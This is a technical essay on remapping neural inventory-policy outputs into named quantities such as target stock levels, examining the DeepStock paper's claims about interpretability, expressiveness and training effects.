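# Remapping the outputs of neural policies into named quantities: interpretability, control and limits

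## What is a learned policy, and what does it mean to remap its output?

Action remapping is a way of designing neural networks that repeatedly make the same kind of decision. The network produces a number whose meaning people already know, rather than the decision itself, and a fixed formula computes the decision from that number. For instance, a network that restocks a shop can produce a target stock level, and the formula subtracts the current stock to get the order. Designers expect such formulas to make the decisions easier to interpret and the network easier to train.

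The main example comes from inventory control, which means deciding when and how much to reorder. In *DeepStock*, Xie, Hao and colleagues (2026) describe a network that reorders goods for Tmall, Alibaba's online retail platform, across more than a million product-warehouse pairs. They use a formula to turn the network's output into an order, and they say that nothing is lost by doing so. Judging that claim requires a few ideas from machine learning and some much older ones from inventory theory.

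### States, policies and training

Suppose a shop sells one product and reorders it every few days. Before each order, the shop knows how many units are on the shelf, how many are on their way, how last week's sales went, and whether a holiday is coming. All the information it uses to decide how much to order is the *state*. A *policy* is a rule that gives a decision for every possible state, such as the crude rule "always order 30."

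In the Alibaba model, the state consists of two lists. The first, I, gives the units on hand, then the units due in one day, in two days, and so on. The second, x, holds everything else, such as the product's category, supplier and profit margin, the season, and any upcoming promotion. In one of the company's tests, x had 190 entries. The policy, written π(I, x), turns both lists into one number, the order quantity.

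A *neural policy* uses a neural network to choose its actions. The network is a long chain of simple arithmetic steps with adjustable weights (up to billions of weights in Alibaba's networks). The *raw output* is the number or numbers the network produces, before any formula is applied. In the plain design, the raw output is the order.

Nobody can write down the right order for every state in advance, so the weights come from *reinforcement learning*. A computer runs the policy in a simulated shop, adds up the costs, and adjusts the weights to lower them. The textbook cost is b for each unit of unmet demand plus h for each unit left over at the end of the day. Xie and colleagues set b to 0.9 and h to 0.1 in their synthetic experiments, so a missing unit costs nine times as much as a surplus one.

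Delay complicates training because an order placed today has no effect until it arrives, and its effects then mix with those of the orders before and after it. Training methods differ mainly in how they trace a cost back to the decision that caused it.

One common approach adds a *critic*, a second network that learns to predict the future cost of a decision in a given state. The critic learns from single steps, with training that shrinks the gap between its prediction for today and the sum of the cost the shop incurs now and the critic's prediction for the next state. The policy's weights are then adjusted to lower the predicted cost. Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), the method that Alibaba deploys, works this way. Critics make training less noisy but, as Alvo, Russo and Kanoria (2023) point out in *Neural Inventory Control in Networks via Hindsight Differentiable Policy Optimization*,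 they also introduce some bias, because the policy follows a prediction that may be wrong.

A *differentiable simulator* doesn't need the critic. It relies on two features of stock control that Alvo and colleagues describe. First, given a record of past demand, we can work out how a different policy would have performed, because stock goes up when goods arrive and down when they sell. Second, the total cost changes smoothly when an order changes a little. So a computer can replay the record, add up the cost of the whole run, and calculate exactly how a small change in each weight would change that total. Glasserman and Tayur used this idea in 1995 to tune target stock levels, before it was used with neural networks. Modern software does the same for a network with any number of weights.

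### The shop's problem and its classical answer

The *lead time* is the wait between placing an order and receiving it, typically five or seven days at Alibaba. Because of this wait, the stock on the shelf is a poor guide to how much the shop should order. A manager who looked only at the shelf would order enough to fill a gap on Monday, see the same gap on Tuesday and order again, and continue until all the deliveries arrived at once. The *inventory position* avoids this by adding the stock already ordered and on its way to the stock on hand. In the Alibaba formulas it is tot(I), the sum of the entries in the stock list.

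A *base-stock policy* sets a target level and, at each opportunity, orders just enough to raise the inventory position to that level, or nothing if it is already there. An early relative of this rule, in Arrow, Harris and Marschak's *Optimal Inventory Policy* (1951), uses two numbers, s and S. The firm orders nothing while stock is above s, and once stock has fallen to s or below, it orders enough to bring it back up to S. Each order carries a fixed handling cost, so s is set below S to delay ordering until a reasonably large order is needed. Without that cost, the two numbers merge and the rule becomes a base-stock policy. Large retailers come close to this case, since they ship many products together on a fixed schedule. The name was in use by 1958, when Simpson's *In-Process Inventories* analyzed "the base-stock system" for chains of factory operations with stock held between them.

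How well the rule works depends on what customers do when the shelf is empty. If they wait and take the product later, demand is *backlogged*. If they leave, the shop has *lost sales*. With backlogged demand, a base-stock policy is optimal even when lead times are long. Alvo and colleagues trace this result to work by Arrow and others published in 1958, and Xin and Goldberg (2014), in *Optimality gap of constant-order policies decays exponentially in the lead time*, cite proofs from the 1960s by Scarf, Iglehart and Veinott. The policy is attractive in practice because it reduces the list of pending deliveries to a single number, the inventory position.

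An example shows why the list collapses in one case and not in the other. Suppose demand is 10 units a day and the lead time is five days. Shop A has 90 units on the shelf and nothing on order. Shop B has an empty shelf and 90 units arriving in four days. Both have an inventory position of 90. If customers wait, each shop will have served 50 units of demand and have 40 left when today's order arrives, so both should order the same amount today. If customers leave, Shop A still ends up with 40, but Shop B loses four days of sales, sells 10 units on the fifth day, and has 80 left. Shop B should therefore order less than Shop A, but a rule based only on the inventory position would order the same amount for both.

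The assumption that unmet demand is lost is realistic for much of retail. Alvo and colleagues cite a finding that only 9 to 22% of customers in physical stores will delay a purchase when the item they want is out of stock, and Xie and colleagues model Alibaba's own sales as lost when stock runs out. Xin and Goldberg note that Karlin and Scarf had shown by 1958 that base-stock policies are no longer optimal when sales are lost and deliveries take time. The crude rule described above, which orders the same amount every time regardless of the state, can outperform them. Xin and Goldberg proved that the best rule of this kind approaches optimal performance exponentially fast as the lead time grows.

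The base-stock rule from classical theory is sensible, but it is known not to be the best one for Alibaba's circumstances. That is a fair reason to want a neural network, which can take account of when each delivery is due, and to ask what happens when someone builds that rule into the network's output.

### Why an order quantity is hard to read

Suppose a plain network outputs an order of 30. That number depends on both how much stock the shop needs and how much it already has. A need of 120 with an inventory position of 90 gives an order of 30, and so does a need of 60 with a position of 30. A planner who thinks 30 looks low cannot tell whether the network has underestimated next week's demand or included a delivery that the planner knows will be late. To find out what the network would output if one fact were different, the planner has to change that fact and run the network again.

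*Ask, Clarify, Optimize* (2026) makes this limitation explicit in a system where a language model explains inventory policies to managers. When the best policy is an s-and-S policy, the language model can describe it in words by giving the level at which to reorder and the level to order up to. When the best policy is a neural network, the language model introduces it as an "on-demand expert" that the manager can ask for an order quantity, one situation at a time.

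Readability matters because people decide whether to follow a recommendation when they place an order. De Kok (2017), in *Inventory Management*, draws on 32 years of work in and with industry and observes that planners overwrite most of the orders that inventory software proposes. Sometimes they have relevant information that the software lacks. Often they mistake noise for a signal, and de Kok says that proper use of the software has repeatedly given better service at lower cost. A readable number may be necessary for trust, but it is evidently not enough, since planners override this software even though it mostly runs classical rules, which are about as readable as ordering rules get.

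### Three formulas

Xie and colleagues give three ways to convert a network's output into an order using a formula. In each, the network receives the full state and produces the raw output μ(I, x). The formula determines which quantity this output represents, called the *named quantity*.

| Formula | Raw output | Named quantity | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| BASE | one number | target level for the inventory position | max(μ(I, x) − tot(I), 0) |
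| COEFF | one number per feature | weights on features of demand | μ(I, x)ᵀ feat(x) |
| BOTH | one number per feature | weights on features of demand, which together give the target level | max(μ(I, x)ᵀ feat(x) − tot(I), 0) |

BASE is the base-stock policy with a network setting the target, which would otherwise be fixed. Suppose the network outputs a target of 120, and the shop has 50 units on hand and 40 on the way. The inventory position is 90, so the order is 120 − 90 = 30. If 10 of those units turn out to be missing, the position drops to 80 and, if the target stays at 120, the order rises to 40. A planner can work this out on paper, but would have to run the plain network again to find out how the missing units change its order.

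The example assumes that the target stays at 120. In the classical policy, somebody sets the target, and a missing delivery does not change it. In BASE, a network computes the target from inputs that include the stock list I, so a change in the stock can change the target as well. Xie, Hao and colleagues (2025), in an earlier draft of *DeepStock*, say that the target should intuitively depend mostly on x, the information about coming demand, with the stock entering through the subtraction. This is an expectation about what training will produce, and the formula does not enforce it.

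In COEFF, by contrast, the designer picks a few features of demand, feat(x), and the network produces a weight for each. The raised T in the formula means multiplying each weight by its feature and adding the results. Alibaba uses five features: recent demand, longer-term past demand, near-term forecast demand, longer-term forecast demand, and a constant, which lets the network add or subtract a fixed amount. Suppose the four demand features are 20, 25, 30 and 24 units and the constant is 1. If the network produces the weights 0.2, 0, 0.8, 0 and 2, the order is 4 + 0 + 24 + 0 + 2 = 30, and a planner can see that most of it comes from the near-term forecast. However, the sum doesn't include the stock, which affects the order only through the weights, inside the network. COEFF on its own therefore gives the planner no simple subtraction to check when a delivery goes missing.

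COEFF exists partly to handle differences in scale, because one network serves products that sell 10 units a week and products that sell 10,000. Alibaba rescales the changing demand information and the stock figures for each product before the network receives them, so that a busy week looks similar for both. Multiplying by the actual demand features at the end restores the right size, so the same weights can produce an order of 30 for one product and 30,000 for another.

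BOTH combines the two steps. The weighted features add up to a target level, and the formula then subtracts the inventory position from it. With the same five features, weights of 1, 0, 2, 1 and 16 give a target of 20 + 0 + 60 + 24 + 16 = 120, and the order is again 30. Readers can see the most in this version: the target, each feature's contribution to it, and the subtraction.

Other designers have chosen other quantities. *Deep Learning for Perishable Inventory Systems with Human Knowledge* (2026) compares a "black-box" network that outputs orders with one that outputs a target for *projected* inventory, the stock the shop can expect to have at a later point. *Projected Inventory Level Policies for Lost Sales Inventory Systems* (2021) explains that with backlogged demand this target gives the same rule as a base-stock level, because raising the inventory position to a fixed level also raises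 the expected stock at delivery time to a fixed level. With lost sales the two targets differ, just as Shops A and B did, so the orders depend on which quantity the formula uses as its "target stock level".

### Two things that remapping is not

Action remapping is easy to confuse with explaining a network after training. Someone who explains a finished network leaves it as it is and studies its behavior from outside. Maggiar, Andaz and colleagues (2025), in *Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management*, did this at Amazon. Their network outputs purchase quantities, so to find the level it was ordering up to, they had to feed it different stock levels and watch how the purchases changed. With BASE that number is simply there, as a step in computing every order. An outside explanation can also misdescribe the network, whereas a BASE order always equals the target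 minus the position, or zero. (This guarantees the arithmetic. Whether the "target" behaves as a planner would expect of a target is another matter.)

Remapping also differs from a *structural penalty*, a cost that designers add during training when the policy breaks a rule that good policies are known to obey. Maggiar and colleagues used such penalties too. With a penalty, the network still outputs an order, and it may still break the rule if doing so reduces other costs enough. Remapping changes what the output stands for and leaves the costs unchanged.

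Xie and colleagues call their formulas "policy regularizations", which is confusing because "regularization" in machine learning very often means adding a penalty, and their formulas don't add one. Their other term, "action remapping", describes the formulas better.

### The claim

A design choice is a *restriction* if it makes some policies impossible to represent, however long the network trains. Ordering up to a single fixed target is a restriction because it forces Shops A and B to place the same order. Xie and colleagues say that BASE is not a restriction, although it has the same form. They write that the formulas make decisions easier to interpret "without constraining the space of achievable policies".

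This wording is newer than the method. The November 2025 draft contains the same three formulas but not this claim. Where it compares them with penalty methods, it describes its approach as "directly restricting the policy space", which is close to the opposite of the claim. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), by other authors, has since adopted the newer description. It calls the formulas an action remapping that biases learning toward sensible behavior, and adds that the policy stays interpretable. The survey is summarizing the paper here, so its agreement is not independent evidence.

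The two halves of the claim need different kinds of support. Mathematics alone can settle whether a formula excludes any policy, but whether the decisions are easier to interpret depends on what trained networks output and what people can do with it. The two halves are also somewhat in tension. A base-stock policy is easy to understand largely because it excludes so much. The target stays fixed, and the order follows from it. If a remapped network can still represent every policy, it can represent policies in which the number labeled "target" changes with the stock and gives a planner very little information.

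## Can a remapped network still represent every policy?

Shops A and B both have an inventory position of 90, so a fixed target forces them to order the same amount even though Shop B needs less. BASE's network receives the whole stock list, so it can set a target of 120 for Shop A and 90 for Shop B. The formula subtracts the inventory position from each target, giving orders of 30 and 0.

Xie and colleagues say that the formulas do not limit what the policy can express, because the network "can in principle learn to undo these mappings". This is correct under certain conditions, which they don't state. Their synthetic experiments don't quite meet one of these conditions.

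### When a formula excludes nothing

Let s be the state, u the raw output and g the formula, so that g(s, u) is the decision. A remapped policy is then π(s) = g(s, μ(s)), where μ is the network. The formula is *onto* if, for every state and every decision allowed in that state, some raw output produces that decision.

If the formula is onto and the network receives the whole state, a remapped policy can equal any deterministic policy π\*, meaning one that always makes the same decision in the same state. Because the formula is onto, each state s has at least one raw output u for which g(s, u) = π\*(s). Let μ(s) be one such u. The remapped policy g(s, μ(s)) then makes the same decision as π\* in every state.

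The condition is also necessary. If in some state no raw output gives an order of 50, the network cannot represent any policy that orders 50 in that state, however long it trains.

Two policies that place the same orders incur the same costs, so the remapped network can match any policy's performance as well as its decisions. *Continuous MDP Homomorphisms and Homomorphic Policy Gradient* (2022) proves a closely related result for Markov decision processes (MDPs), the standard mathematical model of decisions made in sequence. The result uses a map, which can vary by state, from the actions of one problem to the actions of a simpler one. Given a deterministic policy for the simpler problem, we can build a policy for the original by choosing, in each state, any action that maps to the one the given policy selects. The two policies then have equal value. In action remapping, the raw outputs correspond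 to the actions of the original problem, and the orders correspond to those of the simpler one.

Both arguments cover only deterministic policies. This limitation matters little here, because such problems generally have an optimal deterministic policy, and the DDPG method that Alibaba deploys trains a deterministic policy.

### Running the three formulas backwards

To check that a formula is onto, we can look for a raw output that produces any given order q ≥ 0. For COEFF and BOTH, we list the constant feature's weight last.

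| Formula | Raw output that gives the order q | Check |
|---|---|---|
| BASE | q + tot(I) | max(q + tot(I) − tot(I), 0) = q |
| COEFF | weights 0, 0, 0, 0, q | q × 1 = q |
| BOTH | weights 0, 0, 0, 0, q + tot(I) | max((q + tot(I)) × 1 − tot(I), 0) = q |

All three are onto, and the inversion works even for policies that look nothing like a base-stock policy. To reproduce "always order 30", BASE outputs the inventory position plus 30: a target of 120 when the position is 90, and 230 when it is 200. (Whether a number that moves like this still deserves to be called a target is a separate problem.)

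A toy example in slides by Xie and colleagues shows the same policy in both designs. Demand is 10 units in every period and orders arrive immediately. With 11, 10, 9 and 8 units in stock, the plain network has to output orders of 0, 0, 1 and 2. With BASE, the network can output 10 each time. The inversion in the table gives 11, 10, 10 and 10 instead. The difference at a stock of 11 doesn't affect the policy, because targets of 10 and 11 both lead to an order of zero. Whenever the order is zero, any target at or below the inventory position will do, so many different networks μ can represent the same policy.

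COEFF has even more freedom because it uses five weights to produce one number. An order of 30 can come entirely from the constant, entirely from the forecast, or from a mixture. COEFF lacks the max(…, 0) step, so it can produce negative orders, which the designer has to remove separately. This doesn't affect the claim, which requires only that every allowed order be reachable.

### A ceiling on the raw output

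The inversion for BASE needs raw outputs as large as q + tot(I), but software often caps a network's outputs. In an appendix, Xie and colleagues describe a parameter, max_replenish, that limits both the network's action and the final order. It is 100 in three of their four synthetic settings and 500 in the fourth.

With BASE, the network's action is the target, so the ceiling of 100 applies to the target too. At an inventory position of 60, BASE can order at most 100 − 60 = 40, while the plain network can order up to 100. BASE is therefore not onto in these experiments and rules out some policies. To be onto for orders up to 100, it would need a ceiling of 100 plus the highest inventory position the shop can reach.

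Whether the remapping loses any useful policy depends on demand. The simulated shop orders every two days and waits one day for delivery, so the target has to cover demand on the day of the order and the next two days.

In the first setting, each day's demand is a random whole number between a lowest value and that value plus 4. The lowest values come from a normal distribution with mean 10 and standard deviation 4. Average demand over three days is about 35. Three-day demand can exceed 100 units only if the three days' lowest values add up to more than 88, which is over eight standard deviations above the average for that sum, so the ceiling never matters here. A shop with a position of 60 already has more than it needs, and no sensible policy would order another 50.

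In the second and third settings, the ceiling binds for the most volatile products, but few products are that volatile. Demand on one day depends on demand the day before, and each product has its own average level (5 to 10), persistence (0.3 to 0.9) and day-to-day noise (a standard deviation of 2 to 8). For a product in the middle of all three ranges, expected demand over three days passes 100 only after a day of more than 70 units, about ten standard deviations above normal. For a product at the top of all three ranges, a day of 40 units is enough, which happens roughly one day in twenty. Expected demand for the next three days is then 37 + 34 + 32 = 103, and a shop that pays nine times as much for a missing unit as for a surplus one would want a target well above that.

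In the fourth setting, demand averages 100 a day, or 300 over three days. The ceiling of 500 is well above that, whereas a ceiling of 100 would have been far too low.

The target also cannot go below zero, because the networks that Xie and colleagues train with the differentiable simulator end in a step that turns negative outputs into zero. In the synthetic experiments, customers wait for missing goods, so the inventory position can be negative. At a position of −15, BASE has to order at least 15 units, while the plain network's order can be zero. Unmet demand is expensive, so excluding policies that would leave those 15 customers waiting does little harm.

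The designer can easily fix all of this by keeping the ceiling on the order and raising the ceiling on the target. Xie and colleagues give no output range for Alibaba's own network, so we don't know whether a ceiling excludes anything there.

### Demand features that are all zero

The inversions for COEFF and BOTH rely entirely on the constant feature. If the designer leaves it out, a single nonzero feature is enough. For example, to order 30 units when the near-term forecast is 15, the network gives the forecast a weight of 2 and every other feature a weight of zero.

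COEFF cannot place an opening order when all four demand features are zero, as they might be for a new product with no sales and no forecast yet. The weighted sum is then zero whatever the weights are. BOTH can only set a target of zero in this case, so it cannot place an opening order either.

Products with almost no demand are nearly as hard to handle. If the only nonzero feature is a forecast of 0.02 units, an order of 30 requires a weight of 1,500. A ceiling on the weights could easily rule out a weight that large, and even without a ceiling, the network would have to change its output sharply as the forecast approaches zero.

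Alibaba's five features include the constant, so its version of COEFF avoids the problem. But a trained network is unlikely to rely on the constant for products ordered in large quantities. To order 30,000 units through the constant alone, the network would have to output 30,000, and COEFF is designed partly to avoid such large outputs. The inversion proves that suitable weights exist, but not that a trained network would use them.

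### Inputs that the network does not receive

The general argument also requires the network to receive the whole state. In BASE, the network has to add tot(I) to the desired order because the formula later subtracts it. The network can do this only if it can work out tot(I) from its inputs.

Alibaba's preprocessing makes it doubtful that a remapped network can still represent every policy. The company rescales stock figures separately for each product before feeding them to the network, but the formula subtracts the inventory position in actual units. Suppose one product sells 10 units a week and has a position of 12, and another sells 10,000 a week and has a position of 12,000. If the rescaling divides by weekly sales, both positions become 1.2. If the other inputs also match, the network produces the same raw output for both products.

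Suppose the right orders are 8 and 8,000. The plain network cannot place both orders, because it has to order the same amount of each product. BASE cannot either, because it has to give both products the same target. A target of 20, for example, leads to an order of 8 for the small product and nothing for the large one. BOTH can place both orders, because the demand features restore, outside the network, the scale that the rescaling removed. A weight of 2 on weekly sales gives targets of 20 and 20,000, and subtracting the positions leaves 8 and 8,000.

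The example also shows that, when inputs are missing, remapping can change which policies a network can represent, even though the formula is still onto. Of the two designs, only the plain network can order 8 units of both products, and only BASE can order 8 of the small product and none of the large one.

*Non-Euclidean Universal Approximation* (Kratsios and Bilokopytov, 2020) proves that a type of network that can approximate any continuous function keeps this ability after a continuous transformation of its inputs if and only if the transformation never turns two different inputs into the same one. Rescaling meets this condition if the network also receives the numbers needed to reverse it, but not otherwise.

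Alibaba's network has some information about scale that could help it reconstruct tot(I). Xie and colleagues list "demand magnitude" among a product's fixed attributes, and they mention rescaling only for stock and for the attributes that change over time. If the magnitude is an exact sales figure, and the rescaling divides by that same figure, multiplying the rescaled position by the magnitude recovers the original: 1.2 × 10,000 = 12,000. If the magnitude is a broad category such as "fast-moving", or if the rescaling uses each product's average stock, the network can recover the position only roughly. They don't say how either the magnitude or the rescaling is defined. From what they do report, I think the deployed network can come close to most policies, and that nobody outside the company can show that it reaches all of them.

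Some designers withhold the stock list from the network on purpose, which turns BASE into a genuine restriction.

### From every policy to the ones a network can hold

So far, μ could be any function. A real network has a fixed number of units, so it can represent only a small part of all possible policies, and training is likely to find an even smaller part. "The space of achievable policies" could refer to any of these three sets, but the inversion argument covers only the set of all possible policies.

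The *universal approximation theorem* is the usual way to extend a result about all functions to networks. *HardNet* (Min and Azizan, 2024) states that a network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as we like, given enough units, provided that the units do not simply compute polynomials. It also cites a result for deep networks built from ReLU units, which output max(z, 0) for an input z. With enough layers, such networks can approximate essentially any function with a small average error if and only if each layer may be at least as wide as the number of inputs plus one, or the number of outputs if that is larger. Alibaba's x has 190 entries, and a lead time of seven days adds seven stock figures, so the minimum width would be 198 whether the network outputs one order, one target or five weights.

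A good approximation of the raw output must also give a good approximation of the order. With BASE, if the target is off by at most 2 units, the order is too, because subtracting the position and cutting off at zero cannot enlarge an error. COEFF multiplies errors by the features. With demand features of 20,000, 25,000, 30,000 and 24,000 units, an error of 0.001 in each weight can shift the order by 99 units, which is tolerable on an order of 30,000.

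Kratsios and Bilokopytov also prove a general result about output formulas, but it covers only formulas that stay the same in every state, so it doesn't apply to BASE, which subtracts a number that depends on the state. Min and Azizan add a final layer that forces a network's output to obey limits that depend on the input, and they prove that the network can still approximate every continuous function that obeys those limits. Their layer doesn't change outputs that already obey the limits, so every allowed output remains reachable. They also note that if the output has to stay below 1, a network could satisfy the limit by always outputting the same constant below 1, but it could then express almost nothing else.

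These theorems permit networks of any size, so they don't settle whether BASE needs a much bigger network than the plain design. One or two extra units per hidden layer are enough. In a plain ReLU network that outputs orders, an extra unit in the first hidden layer can sum the stock list to get tot(I). A ReLU unit passes positive numbers through unchanged, so one extra unit in each later layer can copy this value forward. The last step adds it to the order, which gives the target that BASE requires. If the inventory position can be negative, two extra units per layer are enough, since max(t, 0) − max(−t, 0) = t for any number t.

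In their first synthetic setting, Xie and colleagues give the DDPG policy two hidden layers of 64 units. Assuming ReLU units and no ceiling on the target, a BASE network with 66 units in each layer could exactly reproduce any policy this plain network can represent. A plain network can also copy a BASE network by carrying the position forward, subtracting it from the target and cutting off the result at zero. So at practical sizes, the two designs can represent nearly the same policies.

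A COEFF network, by contrast, can represent everything that a plain network of the same size can, and more. It can copy a plain network with no extra hidden units by using the plain output as the weight on the constant and setting the other four weights to zero. A plain ReLU network cannot copy COEFF exactly, because a plain network's output is piecewise linear, whereas COEFF multiplies the weights its network outputs by demand features and so produces curves.

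Even if a network can represent a policy, training may not find it. When the network's output barely varies, the plain design places a nearly constant order, while BASE follows something close to a base-stock policy, so training starts from very different policies in the two designs.

### "Restricting" and "without constraining"

The final version of *DeepStock* describes its formulas in two ways that are hard to reconcile. The introduction says that they "do not restrict the expressiveness of the policy class". But the literature review still says that the formulas, unlike penalty methods, restrict the policy "structure". Xie and colleagues changed only that word from the earlier draft, which said "space". The softer word could, at a stretch, mean the form of the formula rather than the set of policies.

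Both versions say that COEFF "ensures that larger historical and forecasted demands imply larger orders", and the final version adds that BASE "ensures a stable total inventory". A formula that can express every policy cannot ensure either of these. BASE can represent "always order 30", which lets the stock drift up or down with demand. COEFF can give the forecast a negative weight, or lower the weight as demand rises. In an example from the slides by Xie and colleagues, the desired weight on recent demand falls from 1.1 to 1.0 when that demand rises from 1,000 to 1,100 units, so its contribution to the order stays at 1,100.

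The mathematics supports "without constraining", but not "restricting" or "ensures", for the three formulas as written, given the full state, unlimited outputs and a constant feature. For BASE as the synthetic experiments ran it, with a ceiling of 100, "restricting" is true, although the ceiling mostly excludes policies that nobody would want. In the final version, the sentence containing "ensures a stable total inventory" also uses a more accurate verb, "discourages", for BASE's effect on large orders when the shop already has plenty of stock. A formula can discourage a policy without excluding it, but only through its effect on training.

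## Why does training change if no policy is ruled out?

Training adjusts a network's weights, which affect the policy only through the network and any formula applied to its output. Two designs that can represent the same policies may therefore reach them by different routes and at different speeds, and one may get stuck where the other does not.

Suppose a shop orders 20 units when it should order 30, and each extra unit would save 0.9. *Gradient descent*, the standard training method, changes the raw output in the direction that lowers the cost. The size of the change is the slope of the cost with respect to the raw output, times a small step size, say 0.1. If the raw output is the order, the order rises by 0.09. If the order is ten times the raw output, the slope is ten times as large, so the raw output rises by 0.9 and the order by 9. Both formulas can produce every order, but one training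 step changes the order a hundred times as much with the second.

*Beyond Softmax and Entropy* (2026) reports that softmax, the usual formula for turning a network's scores into the probability of each action, can make the training objective so flat in places that convergence becomes exponentially slow unless designers add a penalty. A different formula with a matching penalty converged exponentially faster than softmax with its usual penalty.

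COEFF makes the effect of a training step on an order scale with the forecast. Raising the weight on the forecast by 0.01 adds 0.1 units to the order for a product with a forecast of 10, and 100 units for a product with a forecast of 10,000, so the same correction can suit both products. In the plain design, raising the network's final constant by one unit adds one unit to both orders, which matters for the first product but hardly at all for the second.

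### The policy before training

With BASE, raising the target by one unit raises the order by one unit, so the training steps stay the same size, but the starting point changes. Consider the simplest possible network, and let p be the inventory position just before ordering. The plain network orders a + b·p. The BASE network sets a target of a + c·p, so it orders a + (c − 1)·p.

As long as orders stay positive, a small change in c affects them the same way as an equal change in b. If the plain network starts at b = −1 and the BASE network at c = 0, with the same a, training both with a differentiable simulator produces the same sequence of policies. For this network, BASE therefore changes only the starting point. In a deep network, BASE is equivalent to adding one connection, with a fixed weight of −1, from the inventory position to the output.

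Designers often make an untrained network's output nearly constant. *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a large comparison of training choices, recommends making the weights of the policy's last layer 100 times smaller, so that the first actions hardly depend on the state. That change alone improved results by 66% on Humanoid, a simulated walking task.

Xie and colleagues take their code for two training methods, DDPG and proximal policy optimization (PPO), from the Stable-Baselines3 library. PPO tries random variations on its decisions and makes the ones that turn out well more likely. According to *Understanding the Evolution of Linear Regions in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the library's PPO scales the last layer by 0.01 by default. The case is weaker for DDPG. *How to Make Deep RL Work in Practice* (2020) found that how much the first actions vary in TD3,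 a close relative of DDPG, depends on how the designer sets the initial weights.

A constant output has very different effects in the two designs. Suppose customers wait for out-of-stock goods and demand is 20 units per period. If the plain network always orders 25, stock grows by 5 units every period, and after 30 periods the shop has 150 units too many. If it always orders 15, the backlog grows at the same rate. With BASE, a constant target of 60 brings the position back to 60 at every order, so the shop replaces the 20 units it sold. A target of 65 leaves 5 extra units in stock, but this surplus doesn't grow.

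Mistakes in a constant order are therefore much more expensive. At a holding cost of 0.1 per unit per period, ordering one unit too many each time costs 0.1 × (1 + 2 + … + 30) = 46.5 over 30 periods. Setting the target one unit too high costs 0.1 × 30 = 3. Over 60 periods, the figures are 183 and 6. The plain network has to find its constant much more precisely, and the precision it needs grows with the length of the simulation. This may be one reason why the plain design is so sensitive to its training settings. (Xie and colleagues use an optimizer called Adam, which adjusts step sizes to the slopes it encounters. That helps with steep slopes, but it doesn't make the errors cheaper.)

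Xie and colleagues also tune the output's starting level. In their first synthetic setting, they search between 20 and 70 units for both designs. Average demand is about 23 units between orders and about 35 over the three days that a target has to cover, so a good constant target lies well inside the range, while a good constant order lies near the bottom. If the plain network starts at the midpoint of 45, it initially orders about 22 units too many each time. The search can still find a better starting level, but with only a few trials this range probably favors BASE.

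A plain network can make up for a bad start if it trains for long enough. *Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management* tested a network with no built-in base-stock rule on a problem where such a rule was optimal. After training, the network's purchases fell by almost exactly one unit for each extra unit in stock, so it had learned b = −1 from data. Alvo and colleagues trained plain networks on tens of thousands of simulated demand histories. Across 24 problems with one store and backlogged demand, the networks came within 0.03% of the optimal cost on average. Xie and colleagues had 20 or fewer histories in their first three settings, so a good start mattered more.

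### Noise in orders and noise in targets

A policy in training has to try decisions that it wouldn't otherwise make, and many methods do this by adding random noise to the raw output. Suppose demand is exactly 20 and the plain network orders 20 plus noise. Let ε₁, ε₂, … be the noise in successive orders, each with an average of zero and a standard deviation of σ. If the order does not yet respond to stock, the position after n orders is

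yₙ = y₀ + ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₙ.

Nothing removes the noise from earlier orders, so the variance of the position after n orders is nσ². With σ = 5, the standard deviation is about 27 units after 30 orders and 50 after 100. Random demand makes the position drift even more, because a constant order doesn't correct for that either.

With BASE, the noise goes into the target. If the target is 60 + εₙ, the position after ordering is 60 + εₙ, and its standard deviation stays at 5. The order itself is

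qₙ = (60 + εₙ) − (60 + εₙ₋₁ − 20) = 20 + εₙ − εₙ₋₁.

Each order cancels the previous period's noise. The calculation requires a positive order, but when the order is zero, the surplus lasts only until demand uses it up.

The plain network's disadvantage fades as it learns to respond to stock. If it orders k units less for each surplus unit, the variance of the position settles at σ²/(k(2 − k)). With σ = 5, the standard deviation is about 11 units when k = 0.1, and 5 units, the same as for BASE, when k = 1. BASE's exploration is therefore safer mainly in early training, when the plain network's order hardly depends on stock.

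Xie and colleagues recorded the first 10,000 steps of DDPG training in their first setting, with and without BASE. With BASE, the shop stayed within a narrower range of stock levels, and the *critic loss*, the squared error in the critic's predictions, was consistently lower. They conclude that the critic learns faster because it is trained on each state more often. For example, 10,000 visits spread over 400 stock levels give 25 visits per level, while the same number spread over 100 levels gives 100. The comparison favors DDPG without BASE, since both runs used training settings tuned for it.

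The narrower range comes partly from the way noise accumulates and partly from the ceiling on BASE's target, which is separate from the remapping itself. Each run began with 500 steps of random actions. If these were spread evenly between 0 and the ceiling of 100, the plain shop ordered 50 units on average against demand of about 23, and gained roughly 400 surplus units over the 15 orders of one simulated month. With BASE, the ceiling on the target kept the position from passing 100.

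The lower critic loss is also ambiguous. Costs vary less when stock stays within a narrow range, so the squared errors shrink even if the critic explains no larger share of that variation. Dividing the loss by the variance of the costs would separate the two effects.

A narrow range also has a drawback, since the network learns little about states it rarely visits, such as a large surplus after a canceled promotion. Alvo and colleagues started their simulations from random stock levels, which seemed to speed up training compared with a fixed starting level. Their method has no critic, so it may benefit less from seeing the same states repeatedly.

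### Inside the shop or inside the policy

In the DDPG runs, Xie and colleagues store the network's raw output as the action. With BASE, that output is a target, so the critic predicts the cost of choosing a target, and the formula that computes the order from it acts as part of the simulated shop.

An older result justifies training this way. *Learning Action Representations for Reinforcement Learning* (Chandak, Theocharous and colleagues, 2019) splits a policy into an internal policy, which chooses a point in a space of numbers, and a function that turns this point into an action. The paper proves that, for any such fixed function, the update that improves the internal policy by its own measure is, on average, the update that improves the whole policy. The paper's function doesn't depend on the state, whereas BASE subtracts the current position. But the simulator already has the stock figures,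 so we can treat the subtraction as part of the simulation and apply the same argument.

Chandak and colleagues wanted the network to apply what it learned about one action to similar actions. They tested this on recommending 1,498 software tutorials and 1,843 editing tools, where their method earned up to two and three times the reward of standard methods. In their experiments, the method learned the function from data, whereas the designer supplies it in BASE.

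Putting the formula inside the shop also makes the critic's problem easier when demand is backlogged, because future costs then depend on the position after ordering. All else being equal, a shop with 40 units that orders 20 has the same future costs as one with 50 that orders 10. A critic that receives orders has to learn to add the two numbers, whereas one that receives targets gets 60 in both cases and doesn't need the current stock, as long as it is below 60. This could lower the critic loss even if the range of states is no narrower. The advantage is smaller with lost sales, where the timing of deliveries also matters.

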